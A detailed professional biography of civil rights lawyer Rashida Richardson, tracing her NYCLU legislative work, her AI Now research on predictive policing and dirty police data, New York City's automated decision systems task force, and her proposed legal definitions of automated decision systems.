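# Rashida Richardson: a professional biography of the civil rights lawyer and AI policy adviser

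## Legal training and legislative work in New York, 2008 to 2018

Rashida Richardson is an American civil rights lawyer who works on how governments and companies use data and artificial intelligence (AI). She has been a senior adviser on technology and innovation in the New York City Mayor's Office since March 2026, as City & State's *City Hall hires expert on AI and privacy* (2026) reported that month.

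Much of Richardson's work concerns automated decision systems, which are programs that make, or help officials make, decisions about people, such as who gets a public benefit or which school a child attends. In predictive policing, one use of such software, a program uses a police department's past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Richardson came to these subjects through civil rights law rather than computing.

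### Education and first jobs

According to her CV, Richardson earned a bachelor's degree from Wesleyan University in Connecticut in 2008, in a program that combines economics, government, history and social theory, and a law degree from Northeastern University in Boston in 2011. At Northeastern she was a research assistant to Margaret Burnham, a law professor, in the Civil Rights and Restorative Justice Project. Richardson investigated civil rights cold cases and helped to set up and supervise a legal clinic. The CV also mentions work on "a landmark 1983 lawsuit", which probably refers to Section 1983, the federal statute under which people sue state and local officials for violating their rights, rather than to the year. She has sat on the project's advisory board since graduating.

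Her first job after law school was at Facebook, where she worked from September to November 2011. She reviewed demands for user data from American and foreign governments and advised departments on the laws that govern such disclosures. She then did compliance work for a few months at HIP Investor, an investment firm in San Francisco.

In July 2012 Richardson joined the Center for HIV Law and Policy in New York as a staff attorney, and she stayed until the end of 2014. A large part of the field was HIV criminalization. Some state laws make it a crime for people who know they have HIV to expose others to it, often whether or not anyone contracts the virus, and some lengthen sentences for other offenses because the defendant has HIV. Richardson drafted legislation and friend-of-the-court briefs, and helped people challenge their convictions. With Shoshana Golden and Catherine Hanssens, she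 wrote the second edition of *Ending & Defending Against HIV Criminalization* (2014), a manual on state and federal laws and prosecutions. It was for advocates working to change the laws or defend people charged under them. In her last months at the center, she also volunteered for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) on voting rights and disability rights cases.

### Legislative counsel at the NYCLU

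Richardson was legislative counsel at the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), the ACLU's state affiliate, from January 2015 to April 2018. A legislative counsel is a lawyer who reads bills, drafts amendments, lobbies and testifies. Her subjects ranged from surveillance to fair housing. According to the Berkman Klein Center's speaker biography, *Rashida Richardson*, she led the NYCLU's work on privacy, technology, surveillance and education. She also taught a course on surveillance and privacy at Fordham's law school in spring 2017 and again in 2018.

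The NYCLU's testimony and legal comments from these years often have no named author. Bylines, quotations and hearing records link Richardson to particular positions, but the rest can be attributed only to the organization.

### Interstate 81 in Syracuse

One of her campaigns concerned the viaduct that carries Interstate 81 through Syracuse, in upstate New York. Built in the 1950s and 1960s, the viaduct was wearing out. The state could rebuild it, put the road underground, or tear it down and spread the traffic over city streets, an option known as the community grid.

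In March 2017, Richardson and Yusuf Abdul-Qadir, who ran the NYCLU's Central New York chapter, treated the choice as a civil rights question in a newspaper op-ed, *Equity Should Be at the Heart of I-81 Planning Process*. They wrote that the highway's original construction had displaced nearly 1,300 Black households, and that white residents and investment had then left for the suburbs. Their demands concerned the terms of the project more than its engineering. They wanted an environmental review that drew on the views of Black, Latino, Six Nations and low-income residents, a way for anyone displaced by construction to return, jobs for local people, and affordable housing. They cited the precedent of Oakland, California, where in the 1990s the state's transportation department had involved a historically Black neighborhood in planning the replacement of the Cypress Freeway.

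At a public panel in Syracuse that November, Richardson said the agencies "have to, by law, listen to us" because the review had to cover effects on communities as well as on air quality (Casey, 2017). State senator John DeFrancisco wanted more study of a tunnel, which the transportation department had by then all but rejected. Some residents at the panel doubted the grid because they expected luxury apartments and rents they could not afford. Their worry supported the op-ed's conditions, since removing the road would not by itself protect their housing.

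In June 2018 the state was still weighing three options for I-81 (Streetsblog NYC, *Building highways made racial segregation worse. Can removing them undo that legacy*, 2018), and Richardson had left the NYCLU by then. The state eventually chose removal. Officials permanently closed the first ramp in November 2026 (Jefferson, *State Shuts I-81 Ramp*, 2026), and the main viaduct should start coming down in 2027 (Willis, *Shifting traffic and a new roundabout coming soon as I-81 project progresses*, 2026). Residents and business owners have complained to lawmakers about the disruption (Abbott, *As the I-81 project creeps closer to downtown Syracuse, residents share complaints*, 2026).

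### The "Textalyzer" bill

In 2011 a crash in the Hudson Valley fatally injured 19-year-old Evan Lieberman. The driver told police he had dozed off. Evan's father, Ben Lieberman, had to file a civil suit to get the phone records, and it took him six months to learn that the driver had been texting. GBH's *Textalyzer aims to curb distracted driving, but what about privacy* (2017), an NPR story, described the device that Lieberman then sought, which was modeled on the Breathalyzer but tested phones. Cellebrite, a company that extracts data from phones, demonstrated it in Albany in April 2017. An officer would connect the phone by cable and, after about 90 seconds, see a time-stamped list of the last activities on it.

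A state senate bill known as Evan's Law would have let police run this test at the scene of a collision without a warrant. Drivers who refused could lose their licenses. The bill's legal basis was implied consent, the theory that a person who drives on public roads agrees in advance to the search, which already underlies breath tests.

Richardson told NPR that distracted driving was a serious concern, but that the bill let police search phones "after almost every fender-bender". In a statement for the NYCLU's *Telecom Industry and Privacy Rights Groups Oppose Police “Textalyzer” Phone Search Bill*, she said that the test could "impute guilt for innocent activities". The NYCLU's unsigned *Comments on the “Textalyzer” for the Governor’s Traffic Safety Committee* set out the reasoning. To learn whether a phone was in use, the device would have to read log files, which can also show whom the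 owner talks to and how often. The logs do not show whether the driver typed a message, dictated it or let an app send it. The NYCLU relied on the Supreme Court's decisions in *Riley v. California*, which requires a warrant to search a cellphone, and *Birchfield v. North Dakota*, which bars warrantless blood tests after drunk-driving arrests because a less intrusive test exists. The NYCLU also expected officers to use the device selectively against Black drivers.

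Lieberman disputed the claim that police could already get the evidence they needed, saying that a warrant in New York takes a prosecutor and a judge, and that phone records miss email, social media and web browsing. That gap is a good reason not to rely on phone records, but police with a warrant can search the phone itself. Cellebrite maintained that its product could tell typing from voice commands without accessing personal content, but nobody outside the company could check. The ACLU's *Anti-Distracted Driving “Textalyzer” Technology* pointed out that Cellebrite would reportedly supply no working device until a state authorized its use, so legislators had to rely on the company's assurances when they voted.

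The bill failed in 2016 and 2017, and Governor Andrew Cuomo asked a committee to study the idea. Sponsors have reintroduced it in every session since. The current version was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S05074* (2025).

### Body scanners at Penn Station

Opposition had less effect on a federal trial of body scanners that began in New York's Pennsylvania Station in February 2018. Two months earlier, a man had set off a pipe bomb strapped to his chest in a subway passageway near Times Square, and Senator Chuck Schumer had pressed for a test of equipment that might detect such a device. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) lent two scanners to Amtrak, the passenger railroad. According to TSA (2018), the machines emit no radiation and detect where an object blocks the energy that a body naturally gives off. The operator sees either a green outline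 of the person or a colored warning bar, with no anatomical detail.

In *TSA Tests See-Through Scanners on Public in New York’s Penn Station* (2018), Richardson and Jay Stanley, who worked on privacy and technology at the ACLU, questioned the trial's legality and usefulness. They wrote that courts allow airport scans without a warrant because aircraft are unusually vulnerable, and that it was far from clear that judges would extend the exception to every crowded place. They also warned that a coarse scanner would raise many false alarms, which would push the government toward finer images that revealed back braces, colostomy bags and whatever else people carry under their clothes. Because an operator chose whom to scan, they argued, the scan amounted to "a virtual stop-and-frisk", a reference to the police tactic that had been used mostly on Black and Latino New Yorkers.

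The TSA's description addresses the worries about radiation and nudity, but not the stronger objections about who gets scanned and what happens to a person who triggers an alarm. Richardson and Stanley had less evidence about accuracy. They reasoned from airport scanners and television pictures, not from results at Penn Station.

Los Angeles was deploying scanners in its subway by August 2018, when Stanley and Tajsar (2018) reported that the ACLU had requested the records. TSA (2023) described a further test at Grand Central Terminal.

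### The algorithm bill of 2017

Richardson and Stanley had also complained that outsiders did not know how the scanner's algorithm rated a threat. The city council had just spent several months on the same problem in New York City's own agencies. On August 24, 2017, James Vacca, a Bronx council member who chaired the Committee on Technology, introduced a bill, Int. 1696. Vacca had never managed to learn how the police department decided how many officers to assign to his precincts. ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms* reports that he also credited the outlet's own investigation into racial bias in software that scores criminal defendants with helping to inspire the bill.

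The first version would have required agencies to publish the source code of any algorithm they used to target services, impose penalties or police people. Agencies would also have had to let members of the public submit their own data and see the results.

Richardson testified for the NYCLU at the committee's hearing on October 16. In its written testimony, which is unsigned, the NYCLU backed the bill and traced how error gets into such systems at three stages:

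- **Design.** In Colorado, programmers made more than 900 mistakes when they turned the rules for public benefits into code, and the state wrongly denied Medicaid to cancer patients and pregnant women.
- **Training data.** Police in Oakland decided against a predictive policing program after a study found that it would have sent officers disproportionately to lower-income, minority neighborhoods for drug crimes. Health data suggested that such crimes occurred in many other parts of the city.
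- **Use.** An official who cannot see how a program reached its result can only ignore it or follow it blindly.

City officials replied that publishing the code would give attackers a map of the city's systems, and that people might try made-up data until they found the answers that got them what they wanted, according to *My notes of the NYCC Tech Committee meeting*, a rough record by an attendee, abehmiel. Government Technology's *Could New York City's AI Transparency Bill Be a Model* reported that technology companies objected to revealing proprietary code and that the police department feared losing its tactical advantage.

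Supporters of transparency raised a more awkward criticism. One research group told the committee that people can learn little from code without the data behind it, because the same algorithm can behave differently after training on different data. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, thought independent audits for bias would work better than publishing code. The NYCLU itself had attributed much of the bias to data, so the source-code requirement would not have fully addressed its concerns, though the public testing requirement came closer.

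*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Richardson edited the report, which is openly critical of the city. A compromise draft circulated in the autumn. It dropped the requirement to publish code but required the mayor to list every automated decision system in use, with its purpose, and either say how the city would release technical information or explain why it could not. It also created a task force. On December 7 the committee adopted a version that kept the task force and removed every disclosure requirement. The council passed it four days later, 47 to 0. Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it, and it became Local Law 49 of 2018 that January.

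The New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017) defines an automated decision system broadly, as a computerized algorithm "used to make or assist in making decisions". The task force had 18 months to recommend, among other things, how people could get an explanation of a decision that affected them, how the city could tell whether a system disproportionately affected one group, and what agencies should make public. The law did not require the city to follow any of the recommendations or to disclose proprietary information.

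Julia Powles, a researcher at New York University who had testified in October, called the task force "the uncontroversial path" and noted that it had no power to investigate. Vacca dismissed the changes as a normal part of legislating. Richardson's public position was closer to his. In the NYCLU's *City Council Passes First Bill in Nation to Address Transparency, Bias*, she praised the bill for taking "such a broad view of the problem". A commentary for the ACLU the next day, which the NYCLU's *Rashida Richardson* page lists as hers, was more guarded. It said that outside researchers must be able to examine and test algorithms, conceded that the bill left this to the task force, and promised to watch whether the task force "gets all of the necessary details it needs from the agencies". Richardson left the NYCLU in April 2018, a month before the mayor named the task force's members, and followed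 its work from the AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University where she had taken a new job.

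## Directing policy research at the AI Now Institute, 2018 to 2020

Richardson was director of policy research at the AI Now Institute, which studied the social effects of AI at New York University (NYU), from April 2018 to October 2020. According to her CV, she set the policy research agenda, led teams from several disciplines and ran a campaign to inform legislators and the public. In New York she testified about the city's algorithms, spoke at the task force's public forum and edited the critique that outside groups published.

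She also contributed to the institute's *AI Now 2018 Report* and to a 2019 study of algorithmic accountability for the European Parliament's research service. In 2020, she and Stefanie Coyle of the NYCLU published a chapter on a community's response to face surveillance in schools.

### Guides for advocates and lawyers

Richardson wrote the *Algorithmic Accountability Policy Toolkit* (2018) with Dillon Reisman. Campaigners in New York later gave it as background to organizations that were new to the subject.

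Richardson wrote two further reports with Vincent Southerland and Jason Schultz, an NYU law professor who led AI Now's work on law and policy. *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) covered legal challenges to governments' use of algorithmic decision systems, and the second report, published in September 2019, covered new American cases. She also helped organize a Litigating Algorithms workshop at NYU in June of both years.

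A criminal case in New Orleans shows how hard it can be to bring such a challenge. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) described it from court papers in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*. In 2012 the city accepted free software from Palantir, a data-mining company, and the police used it to map people's social connections and identify gang members involved in shootings. Key officials and the public did not know about the agreement until the press reported it in February 2018.

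The next month Kentrell Hickerson, a convicted gang leader, sought a new trial, arguing that prosecutors had never disclosed the software's analysis of him and his alleged gang. He relied on *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 Supreme Court decision that requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favors the defendant and matters to guilt or punishment. The judge let him pursue the argument, but he still had to show that the undisclosed analysis would have helped him. New Orleans dropped Palantir within days of the judge's ruling.

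### Dirty data and predictive policing

Richardson, Schultz and Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now, examined what happens when a police department uses records of unlawful arrests to forecast crime. Those records stay in the department's databases even if a court orders it to stop making such arrests. They had a draft of their article ready in February 2019, and the *New York University Law Review* published it that spring.

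In data mining, "dirty data" means records that are missing, wrong or in inconsistent formats. The article widened the term to cover police data shaped by unlawful, biased or falsified practices, such as planted evidence and manipulated crime figures. In one survey it cited, more than a hundred retired New York police commanders said that pressure to reduce crime had led some supervisors to alter the statistics. Some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints.

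Such records can distort a program's forecasts in two ways. If officers stop people in one neighborhood without good reason, the records overstate crime there. If officers overlook other offenses, or if residents distrust them too much to report crimes, those offenses never enter the data. The program then sends officers back to the first neighborhood, where they record more offenses that seem to confirm the forecast. The authors called this a confirmation feedback loop.

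#### Choosing the thirteen places

Richardson and her co-authors had no access to the predictive policing programs or their training data, so they looked for places that had developed or used such programs around the time an official investigation, court ruling or settlement documented police misconduct. Many of the settlements were consent decrees, under which a court supervises a department's reform.

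They identified 13 such places. In nine, police data from the period of misconduct was available to train or inform a predictive system. MuckRock's *Predictive policing in DOJ-cited jurisdictions is bad policy, AI Now says* reported that the nine "had used" such data, which is a stronger claim than the researchers' article made. There was too little public information to reach a conclusion about the other four. Richardson told MuckRock that her team could not find policies on data sharing or enough information about the technology in those places.

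The sample cannot show how common the problem is, because the authors chose only places with documented misconduct. The evidence for the nine is also uneven. Seattle's own documents show that its software used crime data going back to 2008, and the federal findings covered 2009 to 2011, so the periods clearly overlap. But those findings concerned excessive force, which does not necessarily distort a department's burglary records. The Justice Department expressed concern about racial bias but made no finding of it. For Suffolk County, on Long Island, the authors had press reports of a predictive system but could not name the vendor. They were also inconsistent about Maricopa County, Arizona, counting it among the nine in the introduction but marking it as unclear in the appendix.

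#### Chicago

Chicago is the strongest case because the city had released details of what went into its program, the Strategic Subject List. The list scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting or homicide, as victim or offender, and Chicago had used some version of it since 2012. A federal investigation of police records from 2011 to 2016 found unconstitutional force, discrimination against Black and Latino residents, and video that contradicted officers' reports.

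The score depended on how often a person had been shot or assaulted, their age at the latest arrest, and their earlier arrests for weapons, violence and drugs. The police said it also used gang affiliation, but the mayor's office said the program had dropped this factor. Another input was a "trend" in criminal activity, which the department did not explain. Because most of the inputs came from arrests, an unlawful arrest could raise someone's score even if it never led to a conviction.

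The list included 398,684 people when the city released the data in 2017. Outside analysts found that more than a third of them had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime, and that almost 70 percent of that group still had a high risk score. Fifty-six percent of Black men under 30 in Chicago had a score.

The department said it used the list to offer people social services, but in a directive it told officers to seek the highest possible charges against anyone who had received a warning under the program and was later arrested. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, evaluated an early version of the list and found that it did not reduce gun violence or make the people on it less likely to become victims. Most officers had received no guidance on what to do with the list. People on it were 50 percent more likely than similar people to have a recorded street stop in the following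 year.

Richardson and her colleagues could therefore show that the scores used arrest records from a period of documented misconduct, but not how much the misconduct changed anyone's score. Measuring that would have required separating the unlawful arrests from the lawful ones and running the program again.

#### New Orleans and Maricopa County

The authors had to infer more about New Orleans. Slides by two city officials listed the police data that went into Palantir's software, including crime reports, calls for service and the cards officers fill in after stopping people. Federal investigators had already found serious problems in the department's arrest and stop records. City documents based on the software's analysis described the people involved in violent crime as mostly young, Black, male and poorly educated, and officers had disproportionately targeted the same group. The authors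 took this as a sign that the old data had influenced the results, but conceded there could be other explanations.

A police spokesman disputed the premise, telling MuckRock that the department had used Palantir "as a data visualization tool" and not for prediction. But the department's director of analytics had earlier described a "risk assessment" database covering about 1 percent of the population, which the police used to choose people for social programs and to support conspiracy cases.

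A federal court had found that the Maricopa County sheriff's office made unconstitutional traffic stops of Latino drivers. Richardson and her co-authors found no predictive system at the sheriff's office itself, but four cities in the county had used or tested one. One, Mesa, bought software from PredPol and belonged to a regional network through which the sheriff shared records. They found no evidence that the sheriff's data had reached PredPol, but the case shows how one department's records could affect policing in a city with no such history of its own.

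The authors found that none of the settlements they reviewed restricted later use of data from the period of misconduct. They wanted future settlements to restrict it. They doubted that vendors could clean the records instead, because corrections cannot restore crimes that officers never recorded.

#### What the vendors said

PredPol defended itself by saying that it used only the type, place and time of reported crimes, and left out drug offenses and traffic citations because officers have so much discretion over them. HunchLab, a rival, treated calls from the public as free of enforcement bias.

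Richardson and colleagues replied that discretion affects other records too. Los Angeles police had misclassified about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offenses between 2005 and 2012, although nobody has shown that PredPol used those records. Callers can also be biased. In New York, quality-of-life complaints rose most in lower-income communities of color where many white residents had recently moved in.

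The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) set out the strongest evidence on the companies' side. PredPol's founders and a colleague ran an experiment with the Los Angeles police in which either the software or human analysts chose where officers went. Minorities made up about the same share of arrests in both groups, though officers made more arrests in the places the software chose. This suggests that the software was no more biased than the analysts, but it does not show that either was fair, because both could have inherited the same bias from police records. The researchers wrote that their results could not show whether the arrests were systemically biased.

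HunchLab's maker took the problem of biased data more seriously. Its chief executive, Robert Cheetham, told The Markup that the company spread its predictions over a wider area, added information such as school schedules and bar locations, and did not forecast drug crimes or prostitution. The Markup could not establish whether these measures made patrols fairer.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had also tested for bias more directly in the Oakland study that the NYCLU cited in 2017. They fed drug arrests into PredPol's published algorithm, which would have sent officers to Black neighborhoods at about twice the rate of white ones. The simulation shows how the feedback loop could begin, but it is weaker evidence about PredPol's actual product, which excluded drug crimes.

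Reporters later obtained PredPol's predictions, which Richardson and colleagues had not had. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that the software directed patrols more often to neighborhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. A few neighborhoods received more than 11,000 predictions. But the forecasts' locations alone cannot separate the effect of biased records from real differences in crime.

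By then some departments had abandoned the technology. Chicago dropped its list after the city's inspector general found the scores unreliable. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general, Mark Smith, could not tell from the department's data whether PredPol worked. In the AI Now Institute's *LAPD to scrap some crime data programs after criticism*, Richardson said Smith's findings showed "a larger policing problem". The department stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the police chief gave cost as the reason. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland followed in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

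### The New York task force at work

Richardson was meanwhile following the task force that the city had created instead of requiring agencies to disclose their algorithms. In May 2018 Mayor de Blasio named its chairs and outside members, including Meredith Whittaker of AI Now. Richardson pressed the task force from outside.

That August a coalition of advocates and researchers sent the task force a proposed definition of an automated decision system, recommendations on each part of its mandate, and the names of more than 127 people and organizations it could consult. According to Richardson's shadow report, the chairs thanked the coalition but did not follow up. The task force spent most of its first autumn and winter discussing the definition.

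At a city council hearing on April 4, 2019, the task force's chairs acknowledged that members still had not agreed on a definition of an automated decision system. The task force also had not examined any of the city's systems, although its outside members had repeatedly asked to. The city did not plan to give the task force or the public a list of its systems, preferring to develop criteria for what counted as one.

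The city had some reason to begin there, because the law's broad definition could cover many spreadsheets, and even the coalition thought some simple Excel formulas should be exempt. But the task force was trying to write rules for software it had never seen, and a few real examples would have helped members decide where to draw the line.

Richardson testified at the same hearing. A week later AI Now published its own chart of systems known to be in use in New York, which it compiled from press reports and public documents.

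The task force then held two public forums. The chairs ended the public part of the first half an hour early, after audience members began asking about secrecy and public education. At the second, on May 30, two tenants from the Atlantic Plaza Towers described their landlord's plan to install face recognition at the entrance to their complex, and one of the chairs met the tenants' association a month later. Richardson also spoke at the second forum. In written comments supplementing her remarks, the AI Now Institute (2019) argued that neither officials nor the public could understand many of these systems, and that vendors refused inspection by claiming trade secrecy, often with no evidence that inspection would hurt them competitively.

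The chairs had told the coalition they were planning meetings in all five boroughs and working closely with community groups. The task force held meetings in Queens, Staten Island and the Bronx that summer but never listed them on its website.

#### The city's report

De Blasio released the task force's report on November 19, 2019. According to *NYC ADS Task Force Report*, a summary by the Barcelona research center CIDOB, the recommendations focused on building the city's capacity to use automated decision systems responsibly, widening public discussion, and managing the systems more formally. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* noted that the report offered no quick answers on fairness, accountability, or even how to define these systems. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) cautioned in a notice at the front of the report that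 the city did not necessarily endorse its contents.

On the same day, the mayor created the post of algorithms management and policy officer. In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), a City Hall spokesperson said the officer would continue the task force's work so that agencies used algorithms fairly and openly. Julia Stoyanovich, an NYU computer scientist who had served on the task force, acknowledged that overseeing these systems was difficult. Richardson dismissed the post as an effort "to seem like they did something".

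### The shadow report

*Confronting Black Boxes* appeared on December 4, 2019. Richardson and more than two dozen contributors wrote this shadow report before the city published its official one, so it recounts the process and offers alternative recommendations rather than reviewing the city's text. The contributors, who came from AI Now, the NYCLU, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and similar organizations, were not neutral, and one of them, Albert Fox Cahn, had taken part in the task force during 2018. But their main complaint, that the task force had no information about actual systems, rests on what its chairs told the council.

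The central proposal was a public list of every agency's automated decision systems, with each system's purpose, the people it affected and how to challenge a result. Richardson and the contributors allowed no exemptions from the list, though an agency could explain to the council and the comptroller why it had to withhold particular details. Before buying or building a system, an agency would have to assess its effects on fairness, privacy and civil rights, and invite public comment. Anyone injured by a system could sue. People could also ask for an explanation of a decision and get one within 20 days, or within five business days if the decision concerned something as urgent as public benefits.

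To detect discrimination, the contributors suggested a version of the four-fifths rule from American employment law. Under that rule, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the most favored group's rate. If a program approved 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.7, and the program would fail. An agency could then keep using it only if it publicly explained why the program was necessary and why no less discriminatory alternative existed. However, the shadow report's loosely worded test applies where rates vary "by four-fifths or more", which, read literally, would permit much larger gaps than the employment rule does.

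The report also recommended changes to how the government buys technology. Agencies should refuse to buy systems that trade secrecy shields from outside testing, and refuse to cover vendors' legal costs when their products cause harm. Contracts should require published tests of accuracy and bias, and a guarantee that the product complies with antidiscrimination law. Richardson similarly told Nonprofit Quarterly that the city should use its enormous purchasing power as leverage. The purchasing recommendations were probably the most practical part of the report, since an agency can set terms in a new contract without waiting for the council to pass a law.

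The contributors also wanted outside researchers to have access to the data agencies feed into their systems. They noted that only the legal organizations suing over racial profiling had had access to the figures showing how New York's police unlawfully targeted Black and Latino people for stops. With earlier access, they argued, researchers could have identified the practice without an expensive lawsuit.

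In September 2024, five years after the report, AI Now's associate director, Kate Brennan, repeated the report's recommendations on secrecy and indemnity to the city council's technology committee. Her testimony, *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects* (Brennan, 2024), was about MyCity, an online portal for city services. The portal's chatbot, built with Microsoft's technology, had told a user that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining of sexual harassment. Brennan testified that when the city tried to find out what data had trained the chatbot, Microsoft replied that the information was "proprietary to the vendor".

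## Visiting posts and the Northeastern law faculty, 2020 to 2022

Richardson left AI Now for two visiting posts that began in August 2020. She was a visiting scholar at Rutgers Law School in New Jersey until July 2021 and a fellow at the German Marshall Fund, a Washington policy organization that works on relations between the United States and Europe, until August 2021. Her title at the Fund is "Senior Fellow" on her CV and "Senior Visiting Fellow" on the Fund's website. The Ford, MacArthur, Open Society and Annie E. Casey foundations supported her research, according to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law. Besides her course at Fordham, she had taught as an adjunct at NYU in spring 2020.

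On July 1, 2021, she joined the faculty of Northeastern University, where she had studied law, as an assistant professor of law and political science. The university's *Northeastern law scholar with a focus on data justice* announced that she would also join the White House that summer. Her leave from Northeastern began that July and, according to her CV, lasted until July 2024.

By June 2021, Richardson had drafts of all three law review articles she published in 2022, so they date from her time at Rutgers.

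### Two definitions of an automated decision system

The New York task force had spent months trying to agree on a single definition of an automated decision system. In *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, Richardson (2022) proposed two, which she developed in workshops with nine other researchers. The comprehensive definition is for laws meant to reveal which systems a government uses, for example by creating a task force or requiring a list of systems. It covers any tool, model or formula that uses computation to support government decisions, and it lists 25 things such a tool might do, from ranking to mapping. The narrow definition is for laws that ban systems or impose heavy duties, such as audits, on the agencies that use them.

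The narrow definition covers "systems, software, or processes that use computation" if they both "aid or replace" government decisions, judgments or the carrying out of policy and affect people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. It also lists typical functions, such as predicting and classifying, but the list illustrates the definition without limiting it because systems "can involve" these functions.

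Richardson tested this wording on software that rates teachers. A value-added model predicts how much a teacher's students will improve on standardized tests and compares the prediction with their actual scores. If the students do much better than predicted, the teacher counts as effective. By 2014, 40 states and the District of Columbia were using, testing or developing systems that linked teachers' ratings to test scores. The ratings were unstable, and in research that Richardson cited, a teacher rated effective one year had a 25 to 59 percent chance of being rated ineffective the next.

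A value-added model meets all three requirements because it uses computation, informs decisions about tenure and pay, and can lead to a teacher losing their job. The word "aid" matters because school officials usually made the final decision. Early research in New York found that principals changed their own evaluations of teachers after seeing poor value-added scores. Richardson described a wider tendency called automation bias, in which people follow a computer's recommendation despite signs that it is wrong, especially when they are overworked or inexperienced.

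Neither definition mentions AI or machine learning. Richardson objected to laws that define these systems by listing techniques such as "neural networks", because judges and officials may not know what the terms mean and the techniques will change. Such lists can also lead officials to overlook simple tools that do serious harm. Idaho, for example, used a formula in an Excel spreadsheet to cut Medicaid benefits by 20 or 30 percent for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, and a court found the cuts unconstitutional.

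The definitions exclude computation that has no part in a government decision, such as an algorithm for solving a Rubik's Cube. Richardson also examined email filters and accounting software as possible exemptions. The narrow definition does not say how large an effect must be, so it would rely on exemptions to exclude systems with small effects. Accounting software, for example, can affect a small contractor's opportunities by delaying a payment, but few legislators would want to audit it as they would a program that cuts medical care.

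### Objections and influence on legislation

Richardson proposed a comprehensive definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems* instead advised state legislators to avoid a "one size fits all" definition and name the particular systems that concern them, so that an agency would know whether a law applied to it. But legislators can name only the systems they know about, and New York's officials had refused to give the task force a list. Richardson's definition is more useful at first, and a law about particular systems could follow once a government had published its list.

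*What's in a Name*, a 2022 survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), listed Richardson's comprehensive definition among those EPIC considered strong. EPIC was not independent of Richardson, who had been on its advisory board since 2020.

Her clearest influence was on a bill in Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022. B Cavello, a former adviser to Senator Ron Wyden on algorithmic accountability, wrote that Richardson's "foundational research" had inspired the bill's treatment of spreadsheets. The comment appears in *Lineage Entries*, a set of commentaries on legal definitions by Winters, Cavello and Richardson. The bill covered "any system, software, or process" that uses computation to produce a basis for a decision, which is close to her narrow definition, but it went further by applying to businesses. It also addressed the problem of trivial effects by concentrating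 on "critical decisions" in areas such as housing, jobs and health care. Congress did not pass the bill, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) used similar wording in a November 2023 draft rule, which covered "any system, software, or process" that uses computation to make a decision or help a person make one (quoted in Covington, *CPPA Releases Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, 2023). The agency may have taken the phrase from the 2022 bill rather than from Richardson, since both the bill and the draft mention machine learning and statistics, which her definition does not.

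By July 2024 the agency had changed the wording. According to the CPPA's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), the rule would cover technology that makes a decision, replaces a human decision or "substantially" helps a person reach one. TechFreedom (2025), a think tank that opposed the rule, objected that the definition covered virtually all software. Another commenter argued that the agency had authority only over automated decisions but was trying to regulate human ones.

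The final rule, which the agency adopted in September 2025, is much narrower and applies only when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A business can stay outside the rule if a reviewer understands the program's output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

| Definition | How the technology must be involved | Other limits |
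|---|---|---|
| New York City's 2018 law | Makes a decision or assists in making one | None in the definition itself |
| Richardson's narrow definition | Aids or replaces a government decision, judgment or policy implementation | Must affect opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 (not passed) | Produces a result that serves as a basis for a decision or judgment | Excludes passive infrastructure such as web hosting |
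| California's 2025 rule | Replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | Must process personal information; excludes databases and spreadsheets unless they replace a human decision |

In her commentary in *Lineage Entries*, Richardson called California's definition "intentionally comprehensive" and credited academic scholarship with influencing it, but did not claim that her article was the source. The final rule leaves out much of what she meant "aid" to cover. If California's test applied to schools, a district could avoid it by having a principal genuinely review each teacher's score rather than just sign off on it, even though the research from New York suggests that the score may sway the principal.

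### Suspect development systems

In *Suspect Development Systems* (2022), Richardson and Amba Kak, who had also worked at AI Now, argued that rules on automated decisions and proposals to regulate AI often leave out databases because they look too simple to need regulation. They used the term for information technologies that governments or companies use to manage vague social risks, such as violence or corruption, and that expose the people they target to more suspicion and harsher treatment. The category includes predictive policing, but a system does not have to predict anything to belong to it.

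Their main American example was the gang database, a list of suspected gang members that police departments keep and share widely. Prosecutors consult these lists when choosing charges, and judges consult them when setting bail. Some public housing authorities use the information to assess tenants' applications. Gang membership is not itself a crime, so a person can suffer these consequences without a conviction.

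Richardson's article on definitions covered the rules for adding people to police gang databases. At least ten states had set criteria by law, and a 2009 study counted more than 22 criteria among them. The only criterion all the states shared was a person's own admission of gang membership. People generally had no right to know they were listed, although California required police to notify a child's parents before adding the child to a shared database. In 2016, state auditors found 42 people in California's database, CalGang, who had been less than a year old when police entered them. Some records were not due to be deleted for more than a century.

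Richardson's narrow definition covers a database like this because the database uses computation to classify people, and the classification informs decisions about their liberty. A definition that required machine learning or statistical prediction would miss it, because an officer can just type in a name.

The errors in CalGang do not show whether gang databases reduce violence. In 2021, Chicago's inspector general addressed the usefulness of such databases more directly by questioning whether one could keep up with the shifting alliances of the city's many small gang factions.

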